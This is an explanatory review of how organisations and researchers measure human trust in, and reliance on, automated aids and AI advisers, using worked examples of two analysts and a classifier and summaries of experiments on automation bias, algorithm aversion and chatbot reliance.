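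A single rating at the end does not show how trust changed along the way. Suppose two analysts both rate the classifier 5 out of 7 after a month. One has rated it 5 throughout. The other started at 6, fell to 2 after it missed a convoy, ignored its boxes for a fortnight and slowly returned to 5. Only the second analyst had a period of probable under-reliance.

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen before, got advice from an automated aid, answered again and then rated their trust, 40 times in a row. Trust fell more after wrong advice if the final answer was also wrong, and rose more after right advice if the person's first answer had been wrong. So operators who see the same number of errors can end up with different levels of trust, depending on which cases the aid gets wrong.

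Frequent questions interrupt work, so some researchers ask only one. Wischnewski and colleagues note that one-item measures are less intrusive but less reliable. A practical compromise is to use a full scale at a few fixed points and a single rating in between. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Software Development Documentation and User Guide* (Neubauer, Fitzhugh and colleagues, 2023) describes software that the Army Research Laboratory built for such schedules. The software offers ten trust surveys, which researchers can give at set points in a mission, and matches the answers to events so that researchers can look for what changed a team's trust.

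### Eye tracking and brain signals

Physiological measures could in principle follow trust without interruption. The best-supported measure is where people look. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged the few available correlations between stated trust and how much people looked at the automation, and got −0.31. People who trust a system more tend to check it less, but trust accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in looking. Other factors also affect where people look. In a 2017 study by Zhang and Yang that Patton reviewed, people looked at the automated task less as their workload rose, although their trust had not changed.

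Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. YangLu, in *Classifier + EEG*, summarises a 2022 experiment by Choo and Nam in which people wearing EEG caps watched four dials and looked out for automation failures. A program estimated their trust from the signals, and the researchers could compare its estimates with participants' own ratings. Such a program depends on the questionnaire it is meant to replace, and success on one laboratory task does not show that it would work in a cockpit or an office. Heart rate and similar signals reflect arousal, so Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, treat them as closer to a measure of stress than of trust.

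### How well stated trust predicts reliance

Lee and See (2004) wrote that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not. Patton tested this by collecting correlations between stated trust and reliance from published experiments. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, with a weighted average of 0.15, so trust accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in reliance. As a rough illustration, suppose 200 operators are split into a more trusting and a less trusting half. With a correlation of 0.15, about 55 of the 100 more trusting operators would rely on the system more than the typical operator does, compared with 45 of the 100 less trusting. Patton and Wickens (2024) call the correlation across people "quite low" in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, the journal version of the review.

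This seems to conflict with the pump-controller experiments, where trust predicted reliance much better. Those experiments followed operators over time, whereas Patton's average compares different people. Two people with the same level of trust may give different scores, and people also differ in how busy they are and how well they think they could do the job alone. These differences matter less when one operator's score drops from 6 to 3. Patton also found that when experimenters made a system more reliable, trust and reliance consistently rose together. In her own experiments, people used automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence was low, so a survey should include a question about self-confidence.

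Two defence studies tested widely used trust scales. In one, Porter and Fealing had 294 people sort pictures of bullets and empty casings online, with an optional helper that was right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time. Participants completed the TOAST trust questionnaire three times, and their final scores did not correlate with how much they relied on the helper once that reliance had levelled off. The participants were online workers who earned a dollar or two, so the result may not apply to people whose jobs depend on the system.

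Ranes and colleagues studied a more relevant group, 17 Army aviators who handled four simulated flight tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. The aviators completed the Jian scale after each of four trials. Their scores did not predict how long they used the automation, whether they turned it on themselves or whether they accepted a prompt to do so. They turned it on themselves more often for tasks that needed constant attention, and accepted more prompts when their workload was high. The sample is too small to rule out a weak relation, since reliably detecting a correlation of 0.15 across people takes about 350 participants. But the study counts against using a trust score to predict what an individual pilot will do.

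Questionnaires are more useful for finding out why operators behave as they do. Suppose the bank's records show that a reviewer rejects many correct flags. If her TOAST answers show that she doesn't understand the system, training may help. If she understands it but expects little of it, she may need to see its test results. If she scores high on both, the cause may be her workload or the bank's rules, in which case a campaign to raise her trust wouldn't help.

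An organisation can also add a question that asks operators to estimate the system's accuracy in the same units as its tests, such as "Of the next 100 flags, how many will be right?" In the payment system, the true figure is about eight. A reviewer who answers 50 greatly overestimates how often flags are right, even if her trust score on a seven-point scale is moderate.

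## Measuring what operators do: reliance on right and wrong advice

Operators' ratings of how much they rely on a system predict their behaviour only somewhat better than their ratings of how much they trust it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice. That leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained, so an organisation has to observe the behaviour itself.

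Many systems already log whether the operator accepted each output, but the log alone is hard to interpret. If the image analyst accepts a box that the classifier drew around a truck, he may have deferred to the classifier or spotted the truck himself.

### Answering twice

Researchers separate these two possibilities by having people answer twice. The tester picks cases with known answers. For each case, the operator answers without help, sees the system's advice, and then keeps or changes that answer. The design comes from older research on human advice, which calls the decision-maker the "judge" and the source of the advice the "advisor".

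In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) use the answer a person gives before seeing the advice to define two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). They argue that without this first answer, nobody can tell whether the person recognised good advice or already agreed with it. They also see an ethical difference between a system that leads a person to abandon a right answer and one that confirms a mistake the person would have made alone.

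### Two operators and 200 cases

Suppose two analysts, Operator A and Operator B, each judge whether the same 200 objects in aerial images are military vehicles. Both give the same first answers, which are right for 140 objects (70 per cent). The classifier is right for 160 (80 per cent).

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right at first | 112 | 28 |
| Analyst wrong at first | 48 | 12 |

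There are only two possible answers, so whenever an analyst and the classifier disagree, one of them is right. They disagree on 76 objects, and the classifier is right on 48 of these and wrong on 28. Operator A switches to the classifier's answer in 36 of the 48 cases where it is right and 14 of the 28 where it is wrong. Operator B switches in 24 of the 48 and 4 of the 28. Neither operator changes an answer that matches the classifier's.

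| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the advice / all cases | 174/200 = 87% | 152/200 = 76% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the advice / first answers that differed from it | 50/76 = 66% | 28/76 = 37% |
| Over-reliance rate | final answers that match wrong advice / all wrong advice | 26/40 = 65% | 16/40 = 40% |
| Under-reliance rate | final answers that reject right advice / all right advice | 12/160 = 7.5% | 24/160 = 15% |
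| RAIR | switches to right advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the advice right | 36/48 = 0.75 | 24/48 = 0.50 |
| RSR | right answers kept / cases where the person was first right and the advice wrong | 14/28 = 0.50 | 24/28 = 0.86 |
| Final accuracy | right final answers / all cases | 162/200 = 81% | 160/200 = 80% |

The agreement fraction is the easiest to calculate and the least informative. An analyst who never looked at the advice would still agree with it in 124 of the 200 cases, or 62 per cent. The switch fraction leaves those cases out but does not distinguish right advice from wrong. Operator A would have the same switch fraction if she had followed the classifier in all 28 cases where it was wrong and only 22 of the 48 where it was right. Her final accuracy would be 67 per cent, lower than without the classifier.

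Researchers calculate over-reliance in different ways, so the same behaviour can produce different rates. The 65 per cent in the table includes the 12 objects that Operator A had already got wrong. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's 2026 review counts only right answers that a person changed to wrong ones and divides them by all first disagreements, which gives 14/76, or 18 per cent. Subtracting her RSR from 1 gives 50 per cent. Anyone comparing published rates should first check what the researchers divided by.

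When the answer is a number, people can follow advice partway. The usual measure is then the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the analyst counts 40 vehicles in a convoy, the classifier counts 60 and he settles on 55, the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means he adopted it. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it does not show whether he was right to change his estimate. If the convoy actually had 42 vehicles, he should have stayed near his first count.

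### Three ways to label the same decision

A first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three views of these combinations in the research, which they call traditional, appropriateness and dominance. The last two columns of the table below show how many of the 200 cases fall into each combination.

| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | A | B |
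|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 12 | 12 |
| wrong, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| wrong, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 12 | 24 |
| wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 36 | 24 |
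| right, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 14 | 4 |
| right, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 14 | 24 |
| right, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| right, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 112 | 112 |

The traditional view compares only the advice and the final answer. Because it does not need the person's first answer, an organisation can apply it to ordinary logs once it knows which outputs were right. The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed, leaves out the four combinations in which the advice confirms the first answer, since these cannot show whether the person relied on the system or on themselves.

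The dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues (2023), is about how far the technology sways people, for better or worse. In this view, "beneficial over-reliance" means that the advice moved someone from a wrong answer to a right one. Under the other two views, the same event is simply a success, so a report that uses the word "over-reliance" should state which view it follows.

The traditional view is enough for an organisation that mainly wants to know how many of the system's errors its operators fail to catch. The appropriateness view is better for finding out how the advice affects an operator's judgment.

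### How accuracy hides opposite faults

Managers are most likely to see final accuracy, and on that measure the two operators are nearly identical. Both do much better than the 70 per cent they achieve alone. But someone who always followed the classifier would also score 80 per cent, so the operators' own judgment adds almost nothing to the classifier's accuracy. An operator who followed the classifier only when it was right, and otherwise kept their own answer, would reach 94 per cent, missing only the 12 objects that the operator and the classifier both got wrong.

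The two operators fall short of that for opposite reasons. Operator A gives up half of her right answers when the classifier contradicts them, while Operator B rejects half of the advice that would have corrected him. Telling both to trust the system more would help Operator B but would probably lead Operator A to give up more right answers.

Which operator does better depends on how harmful each error is. In the disagreements, A wrongly follows the classifier 14 times and wrongly rejects it 12 times, while B wrongly follows it 4 times and wrongly rejects it 24 times. If the two errors are equally harmful, A does slightly better. B does better if wrongly following is more than 1.2 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting.

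A change to a system can also raise one measure and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR by 0.3 to 32.9 per cent compared with explanations based on features of the case. They also lowered RSR by 1.0 to 24.6 per cent compared with no explanation. These intervals are too wide to show how large either effect is, but a study that reported only one measure would have missed either the benefit or the harm.

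### Telling right advice from wrong

RAIR and RSR are easier to interpret together. An operator who follows 70 per cent of contradicting advice at random will have, on average, a RAIR of 0.70 and an RSR of 0.30. The two figures add up to 1 on average at any rate of random switching, so a sum above 1 is a sign that the operator can tell right advice from wrong. Operator A's sum is 1.25 and Operator B's is 1.36.

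Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, makes the same comparison more exactly. It separates sensitivity, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, from bias, a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting. RAIR serves as the hit rate, and 1 − RSR as the false-alarm rate:

sensitivity: d′ = z(RAIR) − z(1 − RSR)

bias: c = −½ [z(RAIR) + z(1 − RSR)]

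The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.75) is 0.67. A d′ of 0 means the operator cannot tell right advice from wrong. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting advice.

Operator A has a d′ of 0.67 and a c of −0.34. Operator B has a d′ of 1.07 and a c of 0.53. Operator B seems to be the better judge of advice, but his accuracy is slightly lower than Operator A's because he favours his own answer, even though the classifier is right in 48 of the 76 disagreements. If he kept the same sensitivity but accepted advice as readily as those odds justify, he would reach about 84 per cent accuracy under the standard model. Operator A is already within half a percentage point of the best accuracy she can reach without learning to judge the advice better.

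Two hundred cases are too few to be sure of both differences. The difference in bias is far larger than chance would usually produce, but the difference in sensitivity is not, because it depends heavily on the 28 objects where the analysts were right and the classifier was wrong. A more accurate classifier leaves even fewer such cases. One that is right 95 per cent of the time makes only ten errors in 200 cases, and the operator will be wrong about some of those too.

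Experimenters often deal with this by including more errors than the system normally makes. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from two models. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases. Each gave 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses, so they appeared equally accurate.

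With the balanced model, average RAIR was 0.55 and RSR 0.58. With the unbalanced one, RAIR fell to 0.12 and RSR rose to 0.75. Participants had become more reluctant to change their answers without getting better at choosing when to change. They abandoned a right answer in about 25 per cent of the cases where the advice was wrong, but took up a right one in only 12 per cent of the cases where the advice could have corrected them. In both conditions half of the advice was wrong, far more than most workplaces would accept, so the levels themselves may not carry over to ordinary use.

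If most of the advice is right, a single score for appropriate reliance rises when people accept more advice in general, even if they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed right advice was not measurably different from their effect on how often people followed wrong advice.

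### How much better an operator could do

People may be unable to reach the perfect score of 94 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern people can learn, from random errors, which follow no pattern. If all of the classifier's errors were random, the best policy would be to follow either the person or the classifier, whichever is more accurate on average, and nobody could expect to score above 80 per cent.

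Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this limit into the measurement. They compare the operator with an imaginary rational decision-maker who can only choose between the person's first answer and the system's advice. The comparison uses four scores:

- The baseline is the score for always following the better of the two, here 80 per cent.
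- The benchmark is the best score the rational decision-maker can expect by choosing case by case, using everything the operator can see.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best score the rational decision-maker could get while following the advice exactly as often as the operator does.
- The last is the operator's own score.

The distance from baseline to benchmark is the most that combining person and machine can add. Guo and colleagues use it as their unit and divide the operator's shortfall into two parts:

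reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − operator's score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In the example, the most generous benchmark is 188 right answers and the baseline is 160, so losses are measured as fractions of the 28-answer difference. Operator A follows the classifier in 50 disagreements. A rational decision-maker who had to follow it 50 times would choose all 48 cases where it was right and two where it was wrong, and get 186 answers right. Operator A gets 162. Her reliance loss is therefore 2/28, or 7 per cent, and her discrimination loss is 24/28, or 86 per cent.

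Operator B follows the classifier only 28 times. Even if he chose perfectly when to follow it, he could get no more than 168 right, and he gets 160. His reliance loss is 20/28, or 71 per cent, and his discrimination loss is 8/28, or 29 per cent. Operator A needs help recognising the classifier's errors, whereas Operator B mostly needs to follow it more often.

The 94 per cent benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who knows the truth about every object. Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group cases by what the operator could see and find the best choice for each group. Suppose haze is the only visible clue and is present in 30 of the 76 disagreements. The classifier is right in 10 of those 30, and in 38 of the 46 that occur in clear air. The analyst therefore does best by trusting their own eyes in haze and the classifier in clear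 air. This gives 170 right answers, or 85 per cent, which is a fairer target for an analyst than 94 per cent.

Guo and colleagues also define "over-reliance" differently, as following the system more often than the rational decision-maker would, regardless of the outcome in any single case. By the upper-bound benchmark, an operator should concede 48/76 of disagreements, or 63 per cent. Operator A concedes 66 per cent, so she hardly over-relies, although she accepts 14 wrong answers that she had first got right. This definition removes a contradiction that Guo and colleagues saw in earlier research. Teams of people and AI often did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people followed it too little, yet researchers traced the losses to people accepting wrong advice and called this over-reliance.

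Applying the framework to published experiments changed what some of them seemed to show. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school entrance exam with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The researchers suspected that explanations had not helped because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance very little, and that most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on.

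In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little by adding their judgment to the AI's. An organisation's own tests can have the same problem. If the baseline and the benchmark are almost equal, the two-step test can show little about an operator's skill, and it is more useful to ask why a person is making these decisions at all.

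The method assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the system's, an assumption that often fails for numerical estimates. It also does not separate discrimination loss caused by operators misjudging the system's chance of being right from loss caused by misjudging their own.

### What researchers have measured so far

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and kept 22 of 729 search results. Twenty of the 22 used some form of the two-step test. Ten were based on the traditional view, ten on the appropriateness view and two on the dominance view. Sixteen reported final accuracy, ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. Thirteen measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance, so researchers are more likely to notice an operator like A than one like B.

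Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, mostly people recruited online. The experiments averaged 309 participants, enough to detect moderate effects, but the participants often had little at stake. Seven studies used a simulated AI, and most measured reliance in a single sitting.

This research has therefore not established what a normal RAIR or RSR is for trained staff. An organisation should compare its operators with each other, or with their own earlier results, before comparing them with published averages. Skilled operators also need longer tests. If a fraud reviewer's first answers are right 95 per cent of the time, a 200-case test provides at most ten cases for calculating her RAIR.

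### Where the two-step test falls short

Asking people to answer before they see an AI's advice can change the behaviour that the test is meant to measure. In a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, some people estimated whether a defendant would be re-arrested before they saw an AI's prediction, while others saw it straight away. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the two groups in the original analysis. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first is therefore a possible safeguard in daily work. But where operators normally see the advice at once, a test that makes them answer first may make their reliance look more appropriate than it usually is.

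An organisation can check this by showing the advice immediately on a random half of the test cases and leaving it out on the other half. Without advice, Operator A would be right on about 70 per cent of the objects, whether the classifier was right or wrong about them. If she behaves as she did in the two-step test, advice will raise her accuracy to about 93 per cent where the classifier is right and lower it to 35 per cent where the classifier is wrong. A different result would suggest that answering first had affected her. This design shows only the average effect of advice, not which decisions it changed.

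The two-step test also cannot measure reliance when the operator and the system agree from the start, as they do in 124 of the 200 cases. In 12 of these, both are wrong. These shared errors may matter more than any others, because no disagreement prompts anyone to check the answer. RAIR and RSR exclude them, so an organisation should report their number separately.

First answers can also become less independent over time. Over their 60 cases with the unbalanced model, participants in the dengue experiment increasingly chose dengue even before they saw the advice. They seem to have absorbed the model's error, so some of its influence is counted as the person's own judgment in RAIR and RSR. An operator who has used a classifier for a year may have changed in the same way, so a few tests before the system arrives would provide a useful comparison.

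### Drafted text and code

All these measures assume that the system gives one answer, that the answer is right or wrong, and that the operator either accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that each of these assumptions fails for language models. A model's answer may be partly right, or may give arguments for both options without choosing one. People question the model and revise their requests, so its influence is spread over a conversation and there is no clear first answer to compare with. In some uses, such as career advice, nobody can say what the right answer was. The language model studies the paper cites mostly avoided these problems by asking people to judge whether factual statements were true or false.

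One proposal is to measure how much of the model's output people keep when they edit it. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, and dividing it by the length of the text makes long and short drafts comparable. Researchers can also compare the meaning of the original and edited versions sentence by sentence, or record which parts the person accepted.

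These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a model drafts a 200-word case summary for the fraud reviewer, with ten factual claims, two of them false. She rewrites 90 words to improve the style but keeps all ten claims. A colleague changes only two words, and each change corrects one of the false claims. By edit distance, the reviewer relied on the model much less than her colleague, but she let both errors through. For factual work, it makes more sense to check each claim, then count how many true ones the operator kept and how many false ones she corrected. A programming team could do the same with the functions in generated code.

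For conversations, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the model's advice a person adopts from one turn to the next, and whether an early suggestion shapes what comes later. They also recommend recording whether people verify the model's answers, for example by opening the sources it cites. Someone who adopts nearly all the advice without opening any sources may be over-relying on the model even when its answers are right. These records need interpretation, though, because an expert may recognise a correct answer without opening the sources.

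One proposal is to judge reliance by its outcome when no answer is right or wrong. Over-reliance then means using the model and failing to reach one's goal, and under-reliance means failing without it when only the model would have led to success. This extends the idea to tasks such as planning, but people can miss their goals for reasons unrelated to the model, and an organisation rarely learns what would have happened if the person had decided differently. Some results also take weeks to appear.

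Ibrahim and colleagues propose these measures and acknowledge that evidence on how common over-reliance on language models is remains limited. They used three language models to sort 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents, and found that the number involving over-reliance on AI of any kind had risen as AI spread. The database cannot provide a rate of over-reliance, because it contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported, and does not record how often people used the same systems without trouble. An organisation can measure the rate among its own staff through a controlled test in which it knows where the errors are, by plotting how often people accept the model's claims against how often those claims are correct.

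## Experiments on following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

In experiments, some people follow machines that are visibly wrong, and others reject machines that would have improved their results. Work on over-reliance began in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and experiments from 2015 made "algorithm aversion" a common term. Which error people make depends on the task, how sure they are of themselves and what they have seen the machine do.

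### Missed events and false engine fires

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether an automated aid makes people less watchful. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew a simple simulator for eight trials of about eight minutes each. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail but said that the gauges and map were always right.

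Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid overlooked 41 per cent of the events it missed, while students without it overlooked only 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although their instruments contradicted it. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

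The aid still helped on balance. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. If students had behaved the same way at higher failure rates, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five.

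These students underestimated the aid, thinking it had announced about 81 per cent of events when it had announced 94 per cent. If trust is an estimate of accuracy, they trusted the aid too little but still relied on it too much. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that Skitka compared this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the job.

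A second experiment, with 144 students, tested some obvious remedies. Neither kind of error fell when students worked with a second crew member, saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction, or were told in training that they must check. Only training that described the two kinds of error had an effect. Students who received it obeyed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed as many events as the other students. This may be because a warning can make people question an instruction on the screen, but no instruction appears when the aid misses an event.

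Airline pilots made similar errors. In simulated flights, a warning display reported an engine fire that had not happened. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. According to Aviation Today, nearly all of them shut down the engine, then said in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias* found that telling pilots they would be held accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues that had never appeared, so an operator's sincere account of having checked is weak evidence that they did.

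In a related laboratory study of monitoring, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer, manage fuel and watch an automated system that was supposed to correct engine faults, all at the same time. People caught 82 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability alternated between high and low, but only 33 per cent when its reliability stayed constant. The difference disappeared when watching the engine was their only task. This fits the conclusion of Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review that complacency appears when tasks compete for attention.

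### Asking a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

People have to decide to ask a chatbot, whereas the cockpit aid announced events unprompted. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what happens when people do ask, in a Wharton School preprint titled *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost £11 together and the notebook costs £10 more than the pen, many people say the pen costs £1, when it costs 50p. A chatbot running on GPT-4o was available beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong one on the others, each with a short explanation.

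The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory, a third of whom had no chatbot. The others consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and then followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. The third experiment had 450 online participants, some of whom earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right.

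| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when the chatbot was right | Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | Wrong answers rejected after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 20.2% |
| Third, without pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Third, with pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% |

The 80 per cent figure overstates the harm the chatbot did. More than half of the answers people gave without help were wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one they were already likely to give. The experiment did not collect first answers, so it cannot separate people the chatbot misled from people whose mistake it confirmed. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, there were about 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations when it was wrong,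 and about 46 more when it was right.

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the machine's answer with minimal scrutiny and stops deliberating. They argue that this goes deeper than automation bias, which they see as a matter of specific errors. But the experiments recorded mainly answers, chatbot use and confidence, so they cannot show whether someone stopped thinking or thought and was persuaded. Participants also could not have known that the researchers had made the chatbot wrong about half the time, and anyone used to good answers from ChatGPT could reasonably expect another. The cockpit experiment is stronger evidence of a bias, because those students knew that the gauges were always right.

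People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77 per cent against 65 per cent for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot was wrong more often. At work, an operator who feels more confident after consulting a system may therefore be no more likely to be right.

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per question. Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to increase reliance on the chatbot, but participants consulted it slightly less often and followed its wrong answers about as often (72 per cent, compared with 75 per cent without a time limit). Accuracy fell in almost every condition, from 47 to 33 per cent when people worked alone, and correct advice became more helpful. Under time pressure, participants who used the chatbot at least twice answered 71 per cent of questions correctly when it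 was right and 12 per cent when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, pay and feedback helped people tell right answers from wrong. The group given both followed 92 per cent of the right answers they asked for and 58 per cent of the wrong ones, a difference of 35 percentage points, compared with 8 points in the control group. But pay and feedback also improved people's unaided answers. When the chatbot was wrong, the control group's accuracy was 12 points below its unaided level and the paid group's was 19 points below. The unaided figures are rough because each participant answered only one question alone, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the damage from a wrong chatbot. The experiment always combined pay and feedback, so it cannot show which of them helped.

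Trust scores predicted behaviour better here than in the studies of Army aviators and online workers described earlier. Participants rated three items from the Jian scale, and in the first experiment those who scored one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. But they gave these ratings after the task, so following the chatbot may have raised their trust.

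### Rejecting a biased system and still learning its bias

The same people can over-rely and under-rely on advice at the same time. In the dengue experiment by von Felten and colleagues, participants read that colds were the most prevalent disease, that influenza was common and that dengue was very rare in Europe. They then saw symptoms that could fit all three. Before seeing any advice, participants showed only partial base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is when judging a single case. They chose dengue less often than a cold, but influenza about as often as a cold.

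Participants mostly rejected advice from the unbalanced model, which had learned mainly from dengue cases, yet their first answers drifted towards dengue. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the pattern of errors and began rejecting the model's advice even when it was right. Its advice still doubled the odds of their choosing dengue over a cold, compared with advice from the balanced model. With the balanced model, first answers moved away from dengue and influenza. A low rate of accepted advice therefore does not prove that a biased system has no influence.

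Participants who chose dengue may have been right, because the researchers drew the cases from a dataset with equal numbers of all three diseases. Someone who followed the stated base rates closely would have missed many of the dengue cases. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much harm the model's influence would do where dengue really is rare.

### Giving up on an algorithm that has made mistakes

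In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested what people do after seeing an algorithm make errors. Participants in most of the experiments used application data to predict how well business students would perform, while those in others ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how far off they were, some saw the results of a person's forecasts, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to base their pay on the model's future forecasts or on a person's, either their own or someone else's.

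People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had also watched it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes. Someone who had expected a nearly perfect model could reasonably lose some confidence in it, but that doesn't explain why people chose a forecaster they had seen do worse. People may judge a model against perfection and a person against other people. Some also hope that a person will improve with practice but expect the model to keep making the same errors.

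In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers let some people adjust the model's forecasts before committing to use them. Many more chose the model, and their forecasts improved as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so people seemed to care more about having some control than about how much they had. Their adjustments could make good forecasts worse, but a tight limit kept that damage small.

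The experimental design affects how these findings apply to operators. Participants made one choice for a series of forecasts, much like a manager deciding whether to buy a system or an analyst deciding whether to switch it on. The fraud reviewer, by contrast, makes hundreds of small decisions while the system stays on. She can think poorly of it, as Skitka's students did of their aid, and still follow its next instruction.

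### False alarms

Operators see false alarms constantly but may never learn of a missed event. Unless the sensor itself improves, lowering an alarm's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. The choice of threshold affects both how people respond to an alarm and how closely they watch when it is silent.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had students track a target while an alarm helped them monitor a second task. When the alarm often missed events, students watched the second task more closely. When it often gave false alarms, they became less responsive to it and also less willing to leave the second task unwatched when the alarm was silent. False alarms did more harm overall, apparently because students began to doubt the whole device.

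*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports a less discouraging result from an experiment in which student pilots performed a tracking task that resembled flying while a traffic display warned of possible collisions. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with fewer alerts but did better at the tracking task. The paper concludes that a bias towards false alerts can be justified because missed conflicts have serious consequences. The results may differ partly because these pilots could check alerts on the traffic display. A false alert is understandable when two aircraft nearly conflict, but one with no visible cause makes the device seem broken.

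The best evidence on trained staff also shows no simple "cry wolf" effect. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined records of 495 alerts at US air traffic control centres, nearly half of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded.

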